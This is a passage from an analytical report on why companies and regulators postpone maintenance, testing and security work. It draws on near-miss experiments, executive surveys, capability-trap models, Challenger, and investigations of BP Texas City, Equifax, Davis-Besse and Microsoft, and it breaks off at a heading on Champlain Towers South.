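The same researchers found a similar effect with natural hazards. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin studied professional risk experts and members of the public. People who had experienced a near miss with a flood or hurricane took less protective action against later ones, according to the press release on Newswise. The effect seems to depend on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they see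 it as a disaster that almost happened. A company that investigates near misses as if they were accidents is in effect choosing the more cautious interpretation.

There is less evidence from outside this group, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) used four studies to examine why near misses lead to risky choices, and attributes those choices to people neglecting the underlying odds in favor of details of the case at hand. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on an experiment in which 142 pilots read about flights that had taken off into the same conditions. The pilots judged the decisions behind a close call much like those behind an uneventful flight, but thought worse of the decisions when the flight ended in a crash. Professional training did not prevent the error in the NASA sample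 or among these pilots. However, both groups were judging other people's decisions on paper, without the checklists and colleagues they would have at work.

### What finance executives say they would cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked people who choose between safety spending and quarterly results about that choice. They surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. Of these, 267 answered an email sent to 3,174 members of a professional body, and 134 filled in a paper form at a New York conference in November 2003. The overall response rate was 10.4%.

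The executives had to imagine that the quarter was almost over and that earnings looked likely to fall below target. They rated what their company might do within the accounting rules. Of the 304 who rated cutting discretionary spending "(e.g. R&D, advertising, maintenance, etc.)", 79.9% agreed that their company might do it. For other options, 55.3% said it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value, and only 7.9% said it might change its accounting assumptions.

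In another question, the executives estimated the probability of going ahead with a project that would return 16% in a company whose cost of capital is 12%. The average was 80% when accepting the project would leave earnings exactly at the level analysts expected, and 59% when it would push earnings ten cents a share below that level. The project's value was the same in both cases, so the earnings target accounts for the difference.

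Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 finance chiefs. Deferring maintenance came up as one way to meet a target, and 15 of the 20 thought every company would or should take such steps if they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large. One explained that auditors can question a company's accounting policies but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. An external audit of the accounts may therefore push managers to save money in areas it doesn't cover, including assurance work. Graham and colleagues acknowledge, however, that after the accounting scandal at Enron, executives may simply have found it easier to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the books.

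The survey supports Stein's claim that managers sacrifice value for reported earnings, but only partly supports the idea that the stock market is the cause. Among the small number of private companies in the sample, 86.4% said they might cut discretionary spending, slightly more than among public companies. Private companies have no daily share price to protect, but one private company's finance chief said it needed smooth earnings to keep its bank from getting nervous.

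The 79.9% figure needs caution as evidence about deferred safety work. The question grouped advertising with maintenance, so an executive who would cancel an advertising campaign but never touch maintenance would also have agreed. The question also left out how much the company would cut and whether it had already accepted that the work was due. Graham and colleagues warn that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions. They suspect that executives understate such behavior, since few people like to admit to destroying value. But nine in ten of those approached did not reply, and how they would have answered is unknown.

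### Who gets credit for prevention

A finance chief who protects the maintenance budget may be unable to show the benefit, because nobody can point to the accident that didn't happen. Researchers can measure this problem in actual behavior by studying elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in roughly 3,100 U.S. counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

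Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, which works out to roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

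Preparedness nevertheless appears to have been a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their standard error for the single-cycle figure is consistent with anything from about $1.60 to $13. The estimates are also averages, and an additional project would probably be worth less than those the government had already chosen.

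Healy and Malhotra's checks don't favor the explanation that voters are short-sighted. Relief had about the same effect whether they counted three years of spending or only the last one, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Direct payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, but relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, did not. The result is therefore partly about personal payments versus public goods, not only about relief versus prevention. Preparedness spending was also very small, at most $1.59 a person over three years excluding grants to fire departments, so many voters may not have noticed it.

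Surveys by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found more voter support for preparedness than legislators typically assume. This finding and Healy and Malhotra's can both be true if people favor prevention when asked but don't know, on election day, who paid for it. In that case, telling the public what officials have done could change the officials' incentive. The same might hold inside a company whose board sees every missed sales target but no list of completed repairs. Healy and Malhotra's data can't test that, because a board has fewer decisions to follow than a voter and can demand a report.

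### Records, engineers and rules

Organizations can correct the errors that individuals make in these experiments. One way is to pool experience across sites. A company with 50 sites, each with a 1% chance of a break-in every quarter, should expect about ten break-ins in five years, although most of its site managers will have seen none. If the sites are independent, the chance that the whole company sees none is less than 1 in 20,000. Engineers can also estimate a risk by testing parts, without waiting for failures. With a fixed maintenance schedule, managers don't have to feel worried before they act.

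These corrections are also assurance work, so a company can postpone them. Somebody has to collect the reports from 50 sites and compare them. Capita had a rule requiring this for its penetration tests, but the rule alone was not enough. Engineers' estimates help only if managers act on them, and Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that a manager may accept the estimate and still feel safe. Experiments on individuals can't show how often companies let these safeguards lapse. To find out, researchers would have to follow organizations over years in which nothing goes wrong.

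## Studies of organizations that let maintenance and testing slip

Some researchers have followed companies that let maintenance slip, though mostly to study productivity rather than safety. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as oil, chemicals, cars and semiconductors to explain why companies so often abandon maintenance and improvement programs that work. Their explanation is the capability trap, in which people meet today's target by using time they needed to keep the operation in good condition.

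### The capability trap

In the model, output is the hours people spend producing multiplied by capability, the output per hour. Capability depends on the condition of the machines, the skills of the staff and the quality of the procedures. Maintenance and training raise it slowly, while wear and change erode it.

When output falls short of the target, managers can press people for more effort, which Repenning and Sterman call the "work harder" loop. This closes the gap quickly, but the gain lasts only as long as the extra effort. Managers can also put time into maintenance and improvement, the "work smarter" loop. This makes every later hour of work more productive, but the benefit takes months to appear with a simple machine and can take years in product development.

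Once people have no more breaks or evenings to give up, they find time for production by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. This "shortcuts loop" raises output immediately because machines take time to deteriorate without service. The "reinvestment loop" then makes the habit permanent. As capability decays, output falls below target again, managers apply more pressure, and people have even less time for maintenance. The reinvestment loop can also help a company, because machines that seldom break down leave their crews more time to maintain them.

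A small simulation with invented numbers shows the timing. A plant spends 80 of its 100 weekly working hours on production and 20 on maintenance. Each production hour initially yields one unit, so the plant makes 80 units a week. Every month, wear removes 10% of the yield per hour, and each weekly hour of maintenance restores 0.005 units per hour, so 20 hours keep the yield steady. Head office then raises the weekly target to 88 units. One manager moves whatever hours she needs from maintenance to production to meet it. A manager at an identical plant raises maintenance to 30 hours and accepts a shortfall.

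| Month | Weekly maintenance hours under pressure | Weekly output under pressure | Weekly output with 30 maintenance hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 88 | 70 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 88 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 88 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 82.9 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 35.7 | 94.0 |

The manager under pressure meets her target for three months. In the fourth she misses it even with all 100 hours spent on production, and output then falls by 10% a month. By the seventh month the plant that invested has produced more in total, but anyone comparing the two managers after the first quarter would have promoted the one under pressure.

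Slower decay makes the shortcut more tempting. If wear removes 2% a month, and maintenance adds back a fifth as much as before, the manager under pressure meets the target for eleven months and stays above the old output for sixteen. The plant that invests takes until month 18 to get back to 80 units. By then both managers may have changed jobs, leaving the results to their successors.

A simulation can prove that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern and show which assumptions matter most. Only measurements from real plants could establish how fast machines decay or whether a real manager would keep cutting maintenance until there was none.

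The trap also fits some assurance work better than others. A pump that nobody services breaks down and reduces output, which adds to the pressure to produce. The login that Illuminate left open did not reduce output, so it did not cause another shortfall, but it also gave no sign of trouble until an intruder used it.

### Why managers blame their staff

Repenning and Sterman found that managers in the trap rarely notice what is happening and stop, partly because the results of pressure seem to confirm that their workers had been lazy. In their example, a company needs six more productive hours a week from each person, and managers demand more effort. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and credit it all to effort, which overstates the effect of their pressure on effort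 threefold. When output later falls, they conclude that people are slacking again.

Workers add to the misunderstanding by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects, hoping somebody else's would come to light first. Companies also tended to promote people who rescued late projects, so more and more of their senior managers had succeeded by working this way.

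Unlike in simple cost-cutting, nobody in the trap has decided that maintenance is worth less than it costs. Managers may sincerely want both the output and the maintenance, and may even launch a program to get them, but the program adds work for people who already have no time for maintenance.

### A carmaker, DuPont and a refinery in Ohio

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compared two programs in the electronics division of an American carmaker, using company records and 64 interviews with 56 people. The same executive led both programs. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other tried to make product development more disciplined through documentation, formal reviews and a library of proven designs. None of the engineers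 interviewed thought it had materially changed their work.

Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. The engineers said they approved of the new process but had no time to follow it, since missing a product launch was the one failure the company would not forgive. The factory program produced results faster. Production time at the pilot plant fell by more than half in the first year, whereas a development project takes years to show whether a new process has helped. This contrast fits Repenning and Sterman's model, but the two researchers deliberately chose one dramatic success and one failure, and their interviewees already knew how each had turned out.

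According to Repenning and Sterman's earlier paper, the chemicals company DuPont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Companies like DuPont had cut maintenance costs after the 1973 oil crisis. Crews still had to repair broken equipment, so managers cut planned maintenance. More equipment then broke down, which left even fewer mechanics to prevent breakdowns.

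A DuPont team under the manager Winston Ledet turned a simulation of this process into an exercise resembling a board game, in which employees ran a plant. Players who cut planned maintenance saved money at first and then saw breakdowns rise. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The time between pump failures also improved faster at the participating plants. However, DuPont did not assign plants to the program at random, so those that joined may have had keener managers. Company-wide job cuts later limited the program's spread.

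Ledet later worked with BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which started a similar program in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. In one project, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years.

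The Lima team did the work without an accident or an order from an inspector. But BP announced in 1996 that it would sell the refinery, and later announced that it would close it because no acceptable buyer had appeared. The threat of closure may have driven part of the improvement, and employees who doubted the program could leave. Lima had no comparison group, and its figures come partly from presentations at industry conferences.

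*The Capability Trap* extends the idea to bridges, public transit, foster care and health care, but presents this as an initial assessment meant to encourage research.

### Why cutting corners can seem to work

If neglecting maintenance is so harmful, companies that do it should fail often enough for others to learn from them. In *Making the Numbers?* (2014), a working paper later published in *Management Science*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson try to explain why such failures are only occasional. They cite some studies finding that companies that protect their short-term earnings perform better afterwards, and others finding that they perform worse.

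Their simulated company divides a fixed number of hours between earning revenue and building capability. The parameter γ describes how hard managers fight a revenue shortfall. At 0 they ignore revenue and work only to keep capability at its best level. At 2, the maximum when effort and capability count equally toward revenue, they move as many hours as they need to hide the shortfall completely. Let c be capability as a fraction of its best level. In the absence of outside shocks, and as long as managers still spend some time on capability, it changes at a rate proportional to:

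2 − c^(1−γ) − c

The first two terms represent investment in capability, and the last represents decay. When c is 1, investment and decay cancel out and the company is stable. If γ is 1 or less, the company returns to this level after any setback. If γ is higher, investment and decay also cancel out at a second point, which is a tipping point. A company above it recovers, but one below it earns too little, takes more time from maintenance to compensate, and collapses.

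The tipping point depends heavily on how hard managers fight shortfalls, which is represented by γ. When γ is 1.2, capability has to drop to about 3% of its best level before the company collapses. The figure is 38% when γ is 1.5 and 72% when it is 1.75. Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a temporary fall in revenue at a company with a γ of 1.5. The company recovered from a 25% fall, and its managers would have looked good for keeping revenue fairly steady, but it collapsed after a 30% fall.

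A manager cannot easily learn from experience where the tipping point is. In her first downturn she cuts travel and training, meets her target and gets a bonus. In the next she also cuts maintenance, and this works too. The experiments on rare losses kept the odds fixed, so longer experience would have corrected people's estimates. But each of her cuts makes the next downturn more dangerous, so her record comes from when the company was in better condition.

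Watching other companies may also mislead a manager. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each of many combinations of management policy and demand volatility. When demand was volatile and managers pushed hard to close shortfalls, most companies failed. The survivors had smooth revenue, and many had been lucky with demand. Managers who study only successful companies would see good results from a dangerous policy.

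This differs from cost-cutting because the same cut can be harmless in one year and ruinous in another, whereas Stein's model predicts a steady loss from serving the share price. But Rahmandad and colleagues assume that most companies are above the tipping point most of the time, and they leave testing the model against data to others. Their model shows how corner-cutting could go unpunished for years, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The simulated managers also never change their policy, even as the company collapses, though real managers sometimes would.

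### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied engineers who kept checking but gradually changed what they regarded as acceptable, whereas people in the capability trap know that they are skipping something. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, had failed in the cold.

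Vaughan concluded from the original documents that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had been looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and the official inquiry had seemed to describe one, in which managers knew of a flaw and kept flying. Engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight. When they found damage, they worked out the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. As the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

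Each decision to accept erosion of the shuttle's seals became a precedent for the next, and engineers and managers accepted more and more of it. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that the shuttle was safe.

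By the night before the Challenger launch, this history had affected what counted as a good argument. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at launch was 36°F. In effect, the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when a stricter organization would have made managers prove it was safe.

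Production pressure is part of Vaughan's account, but normalization differs from cost-cutting because people don't think they are giving up any safety. Normalization also falls outside the definition of deferral, because once engineers have agreed that some damage is normal, no repair is due and none will appear in a backlog. An auditor who checks only whether the organization follows its own rules would find nothing wrong, so the audit has to use a standard that the organization cannot gradually relax.

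Vaughan reconstructed NASA's culture from archives and interviews, a method she calls historical ethnography. It can show what people believed and took for granted at the time, which accident reports written with hindsight often miss. It can also prove a researcher wrong. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how her own mistakes led her to find errors in the documentary record. But one case can't show how common normalization is, or whether the launch would have gone ahead with less schedule pressure. Organizations accept small deviations all the time, often correctly, and researchers rarely study the ones that turned out to be harmless.

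### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety for decades, shifted attention from single decisions to the pressures acting on many people at once. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives people more work than they will bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Management demands efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and people look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to push work toward the safety boundary.

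In hazardous industries, letting one safeguard slip often has no visible effect, because several independent safeguards protect against the same accident. People therefore don't notice that they are getting closer to one. Suppose a plant has one dangerous fault a year and three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of such faults. On average, a fault gets past all three once in 1,000 years. If one department lets its check slip until it catches only half, a fault gets through once in 200 years, and nobody could detect the difference from experience. If all three departments let their checks slip this far, each assuming that the other two still work, a fault gets through once in eight years.

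Each department in this example has made a small saving that looks reasonable given what it knows. Nobody has the information to weigh these savings against the risk to the whole plant, as somebody would in ordinary cost-cutting. Rasmussen concludes that removing the immediate cause of an accident does little good, because another routine variation would have set off the accident later.

He is also skeptical of some common remedies. People tend to use up an extra safety margin by working faster or closer to the limit, and safety campaigns help only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it. For the plant, that could mean regularly introducing harmless test faults and publishing how many each check catches. Managers would have to protect this work too, because it is also assurance work.

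Rasmussen supports his theory with court reports on several disasters. The organizations involved had all crossed the boundary, so the reports can't show how many others came close and then corrected themselves. The theory is also hard to refute unless somebody specifies the boundary in advance, because after any accident an investigator can say that the organization had drifted.

### Search that starts with a problem

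Managers' attention may be a greater constraint than money or time. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers cannot attend to everything at once, so they look for solutions mainly when the organization misses a target. They look first for solutions close to the symptom and to their current practices, and stop at the first one that is good enough. They also deal with conflicting goals one at a time, which lets them avoid deciding which matters more.

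Under this theory, a company with plenty of spare cash can neglect assurance work just as a struggling one does. Cutting costs would make the neglect worse, but raising the budget would not fix it. Managers respond to missed targets, such as a quarterly sales figure, and an untested backup system gets no attention because it misses no target. After a break-in, managers look for a fix close to the symptom, so they may close the account the intruder used without looking for others like it.

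An external audit could help by giving managers a missed target to respond to before an accident does. Illuminate's C grade did not have this effect, perhaps because no manager there had to answer for it. Cyert and March based their theory on case studies of business decisions and on computer models of companies, so it describes how managers allocate attention in general but does not predict how long a particular safety problem will go unaddressed.

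### Organizations that keep checking

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed not to let their checks slip. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and called them high-reliability organizations. On a carrier, crews walk the deck in a line to pick up debris that could wreck an engine, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting that the deck is not clear. Constant training keeps these routines going even though much of the crew changes every year.

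Vaughan later studied air traffic control, a system that mostly gets things right, as a contrast to NASA. Vaughan (2024) calls the resulting 2021 book her "negative case". Controllers can see two aircraft getting too close while there is still time to act, whereas NASA's engineers had to wait for the shuttle to return.

Unlike Repenning and Sterman's factories, the carriers and control centers also make checking part of the daily job and give people credit for stopping work over a suspected problem. They behave like a company with a γ below 1 in Rahmandad and colleagues' model, which accepts a delay or a shortfall and keeps its capability. Public funding and the lack of direct competitors make that easier, whereas a private company would have to explain the same shortfall to investors.

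The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good safety records. This creates the opposite problem to studying only disasters, because a good record can be luck when catastrophes are rare. Direct observation of the work is better evidence than the record alone, but it does not prove that the routines prevented accidents, because less reliable organizations may have had the same ones. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons forces, which had an excellent record. He found a series of dangerous near misses during the Cold War and official reluctance to learn from them.

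High reliability can also decline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, noted that before the Apollo program NASA reputedly had some of the finest safety engineering in the world. By the 2003 accident, the shuttle program's safety staff had stopped raising a problem that had recurred for years.

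## Accident investigations in which the work had been postponed

Investigators with legal powers can obtain budgets, emails and testimony that companies seldom give to researchers. These records can show who knew that work was due, and sometimes why nobody did it. Official reports cover an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, corrosion in the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor, a data theft from the credit bureau Equifax, the collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building and a hack of Microsoft. At Texas City and Equifax, auditors had reported serious weaknesses years earlier, but their reports were not enough to get the problems fixed. Overdue repairs explain only part of the Champlain Towers collapse.

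### Fifteen years without a flare at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a gasoline-processing unit and pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum, filled it, and shot out of a stack that was open to the air. The vapor exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injuring 180. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

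The smaller postponed jobs included repairs to the tower's level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve. Managers knew before the restart that all three were faulty, but nobody repaired them. The larger job was to connect the drum to a flare, a system that catches escaping liquid in a vessel and burns off the vapor. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, required open drums to be removed whenever a unit had a major modification, but in 1997 it replaced this drum with a similar one. Managers later said the rule didn't cover like-for-like replacements, but the CSB found no such exemption. Because the company had accepted in writing that the work was due, this was deferral in the strict sense.

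Engineers and planners at the refinery had several chances to get rid of the open drums:

- In 1991 Amoco's planners proposed eliminating them. A year later the company decided against separate funding, because neither federal nor state regulators seemed likely to require the change.
- In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have replaced the drums and rebuilt the sewers in every unit.
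- In early 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough for this one too. A smaller pipe saved $150,000. The refinery manager, under financial pressure and unsure what regulators would later demand, chose it and wrote that the refinery should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".
- Later in 2002 BP began a project to reduce emissions from the drums. When the estimate rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers cut the project back to what a federal limit on benzene waste required.

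A rough calculation helps to separate poor decisions from unlucky ones. On money alone, spending $150,000 is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $1.5 billion loss by more than 1 in 10,000. Spending $400 million is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by about 27 percentage points or brings other benefits, as new sewers would have. The choice of pipe looks bad even without hindsight, while the 1993 decision is harder to judge. The $150,000 is only the saving on the pipe, however, not the full price of the connection.

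The refinery did much of its safety work because regulations required it. BP met the benzene limit because it was enforceable, but nobody outside the company could enforce BP's own rule about open drums. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, came close to forcing a change in 1992, when it cited the refinery over relief valves in another unit and named a flare as one acceptable remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in 1994 after Amoco stated that it had analyzed the equipment under an industry guideline and that the hazard did not exist or was gone. The settlement allowed OSHA to check Amoco's analysis on site, but OSHA never made a follow-up inspection.

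### Audit findings that stayed open

BP executives knew that the Texas City refinery was in poor condition. In 2002 a new site director described its equipment as "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team reported serious concerns about a major accident and recommended an additional $235 million in maintenance spending. Executives in London saw the results. A second team, asked why the refinery had deteriorated, found that maintenance spending had fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999. In 2003 auditors working under BP's group-wide safety policy reported that safety actions were passing their due dates without anyone intervening. The site director was disappointed because "many things have shown up before".

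The refinery aimed to complete 90% of its process safety actions, which concern fires, explosions and leaks, on time. It completed 95% on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager in charge said the rate had dropped since 2003, when the company stopped counting it toward bonuses. At the end of 2004 the refinery had closed only 33% of the actions from its investigations of process safety incidents. Half of the bonus now depended on costs and 10% on safety, which the company measured by the rate of personal injuries. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but the evidence comes from only one site over two years, when budgets and leadership also changed.

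BP's vice president for refinery safety told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The injury rate counts common injuries such as falls and cuts, and hardly reflects the condition of a relief valve. In 2004 the refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever, although three workers died there that year.

In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at a BP refinery and interviewed 112. They reported that people found it more acceptable to save money on equipment maintenance than on personal safety, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. Around the same time, BP's refining executives in London asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's head objected and got less than half of the cut restored, after a year in which the refinery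 had made more than $1 billion in profit.

One open action concerned the unit that exploded. A safety review in 1993 had called for a check that the unit's relief valves were the right size. An engineer closed the item in 1994, wrongly believing that a contractor had examined all the pipes involved. A count of closed items would have recorded this as a success, although the work had not been done. A 2003 review raised the matter again, and the refinery set a deadline of March 31, 2005, which fell eight days after the explosion.

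Equifax, which keeps credit records on American consumers, also postponed security work, though it had fewer warnings. In April 2015 it adopted a policy on patching, or installing fixes for known software flaws. It then audited its own systems and found more than 8,500 flaws with overdue patches, over 1,000 of them in systems reachable from outside the company, SecurityWeek reported. Almost 90% of the overdue patches were for critical or high-severity flaws, according to IT Pro's *The Equifax Effect*. Nobody did a follow-up audit to check whether the company had fixed the problems, according to *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* (Bushell-Embling, 2019). In 2017 intruders stole personal records on 145 million Americans.

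A 2015 audit found that Equifax had a backlog of 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities and did not follow its own patching rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* treats the audit as proof that the company had known of its weaknesses for years. The flaw the intruders used, in a common tool for building websites called Apache Struts, became public only in 2017, so it can't have been among the 8,500. Equifax was still not following its patching rules that year. Clearing the whole backlog in 2015 would not have protected the company if it had then gone back to its old routine.

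Auditors at both companies could describe a problem but could not make anyone pay to fix it, and at Equifax nobody followed up. This fits the economic models' prediction that an audit changes little without a penalty or an order to repair. The 1992 OSHA citation fits less neatly, because OSHA had those powers. It dropped the penalty in exchange for the company's assurance and never checked whether the assurance held.

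### The dispute over cost-cutting at BP

BP disputed the CSB's conclusion that cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable. Its spokesman said maintenance spending had risen in the years before the explosion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The CSB agreed that total maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but found that much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. DuPont had the same experience after its own cuts to planned maintenance.

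CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found no evidence that BP had intentionally held back safety spending to cut costs. BP had set up the panel at the CSB's urging. The panel and the CSB may disagree less than they seem to, because the panel was not asked to find the causes of the explosion, and a manager can approve cuts that make a plant more dangerous without intending that result. At least one BP manager did see that cuts could be dangerous. In 1999, the head of another BP refinery judged a 25% cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

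After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. OSHA did not fully inspect any of the refinery's other 29 units, although the settlement required BP to hire an expert to audit them. BP examined the 22 comparable drums at its five US refineries, found that 17 handled flammable material, and promised to eliminate those 17. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* reports that BP also wrote new rules to keep trailers away from hazardous units. The Baker Panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years.

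These measures dealt with the equipment that had failed but did not ensure that BP's refineries would act on every later warning. In 2019 flammable liquid began to fill the wrong vessel at the BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Investigators at the site recognized signs of a possible catastrophe but assigned no work to prevent a repeat, and a similar overflow in 2022 led to a fatal fire, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*.

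### A negotiated deadline at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, postponed an inspection with its regulator's consent. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked plants at high risk of cracks around the openings in the reactor's steel lid to inspect them by December 31. FirstEnergy planned to shut down for refueling on March 30, 2002. The two agreed to a February 16 shutdown, with extra precautions until then, according to NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear campaign group. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, FirstEnergy had argued that an earlier shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages.

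The shutdown revealed that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the six-inch lid. The audit office of the US Congress called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 (GAO, 2004). Nobody was hurt. Davis-Besse was the only one of the five organizations to find its problem by doing the postponed work, before an accident or a break-in.

The NRC's Inspector General, who audits the agency from within, concluded that safety officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown, and attributed the roughly six-week delay largely to the staff's worries about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman sharply criticized this conclusion, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC (2003) replied that December 31 had never been an inflexible deadline, because its request had allowed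 plants to make a case for a later date. It added that FirstEnergy had made such a case and that the Inspector General had not challenged the staff's technical assessment of it.

The NRC may be right about its own rules, but a deadline is weak if a plant can argue its way out of it. The technical assessment was also weak. In November 2001 a FirstEnergy vice president had told the agency that there was "a high likelihood" of leaks, according to NIRS. NRC staff estimated a risk above their normal guidelines but did not consider it undue for the public. They did not know about the cavity when they made that estimate, and only an inspection could reveal it. A regulator that uses a calculation to decide whether an inspection can wait has to assume that the inspection will find nothing unexpected.

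The six-week delay probably mattered less than the previous two years. GAO's report includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector saw during the refueling shutdown in 2000. Responding to those deposits earlier would have saved far more of the steel than inspecting in December instead of February. After the discovery, the NRC sent a special inspection team and required the plant to get its approval before restarting.

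### Microsoft's old key

Microsoft stopped replacing the secret signing keys for its consumer accounts because the process had led to a major cloud outage in 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. Microsoft's systems use these keys to create the digital passes that let people into their email, and anyone who obtains a key can forge passes. Companies replace their keys from time to time so that a stolen one stops working. Microsoft had done this by hand, and not often, and no automated system took over when it stopped.

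In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese state used a key from 2016 to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

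A short pause after the outage was reasonable, because a hasty replacement could have cut off customers again, but without an end date the pause became deferral. Microsoft's managers had seen the harm that replacing keys could do and had no comparable experience of the harm an old key could do, much like the students in the Haifa experiment who had never drawn the large loss. New keys might not have stopped this intruder, however. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the 2016 key, so the same method might have worked on a newer one.

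Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, blamed decisions that gave enterprise security low priority, but also saw significant effort by the company to clear old technical debt. Microsoft later tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals.

### Champlain Towers South and repairs that might not have been enough

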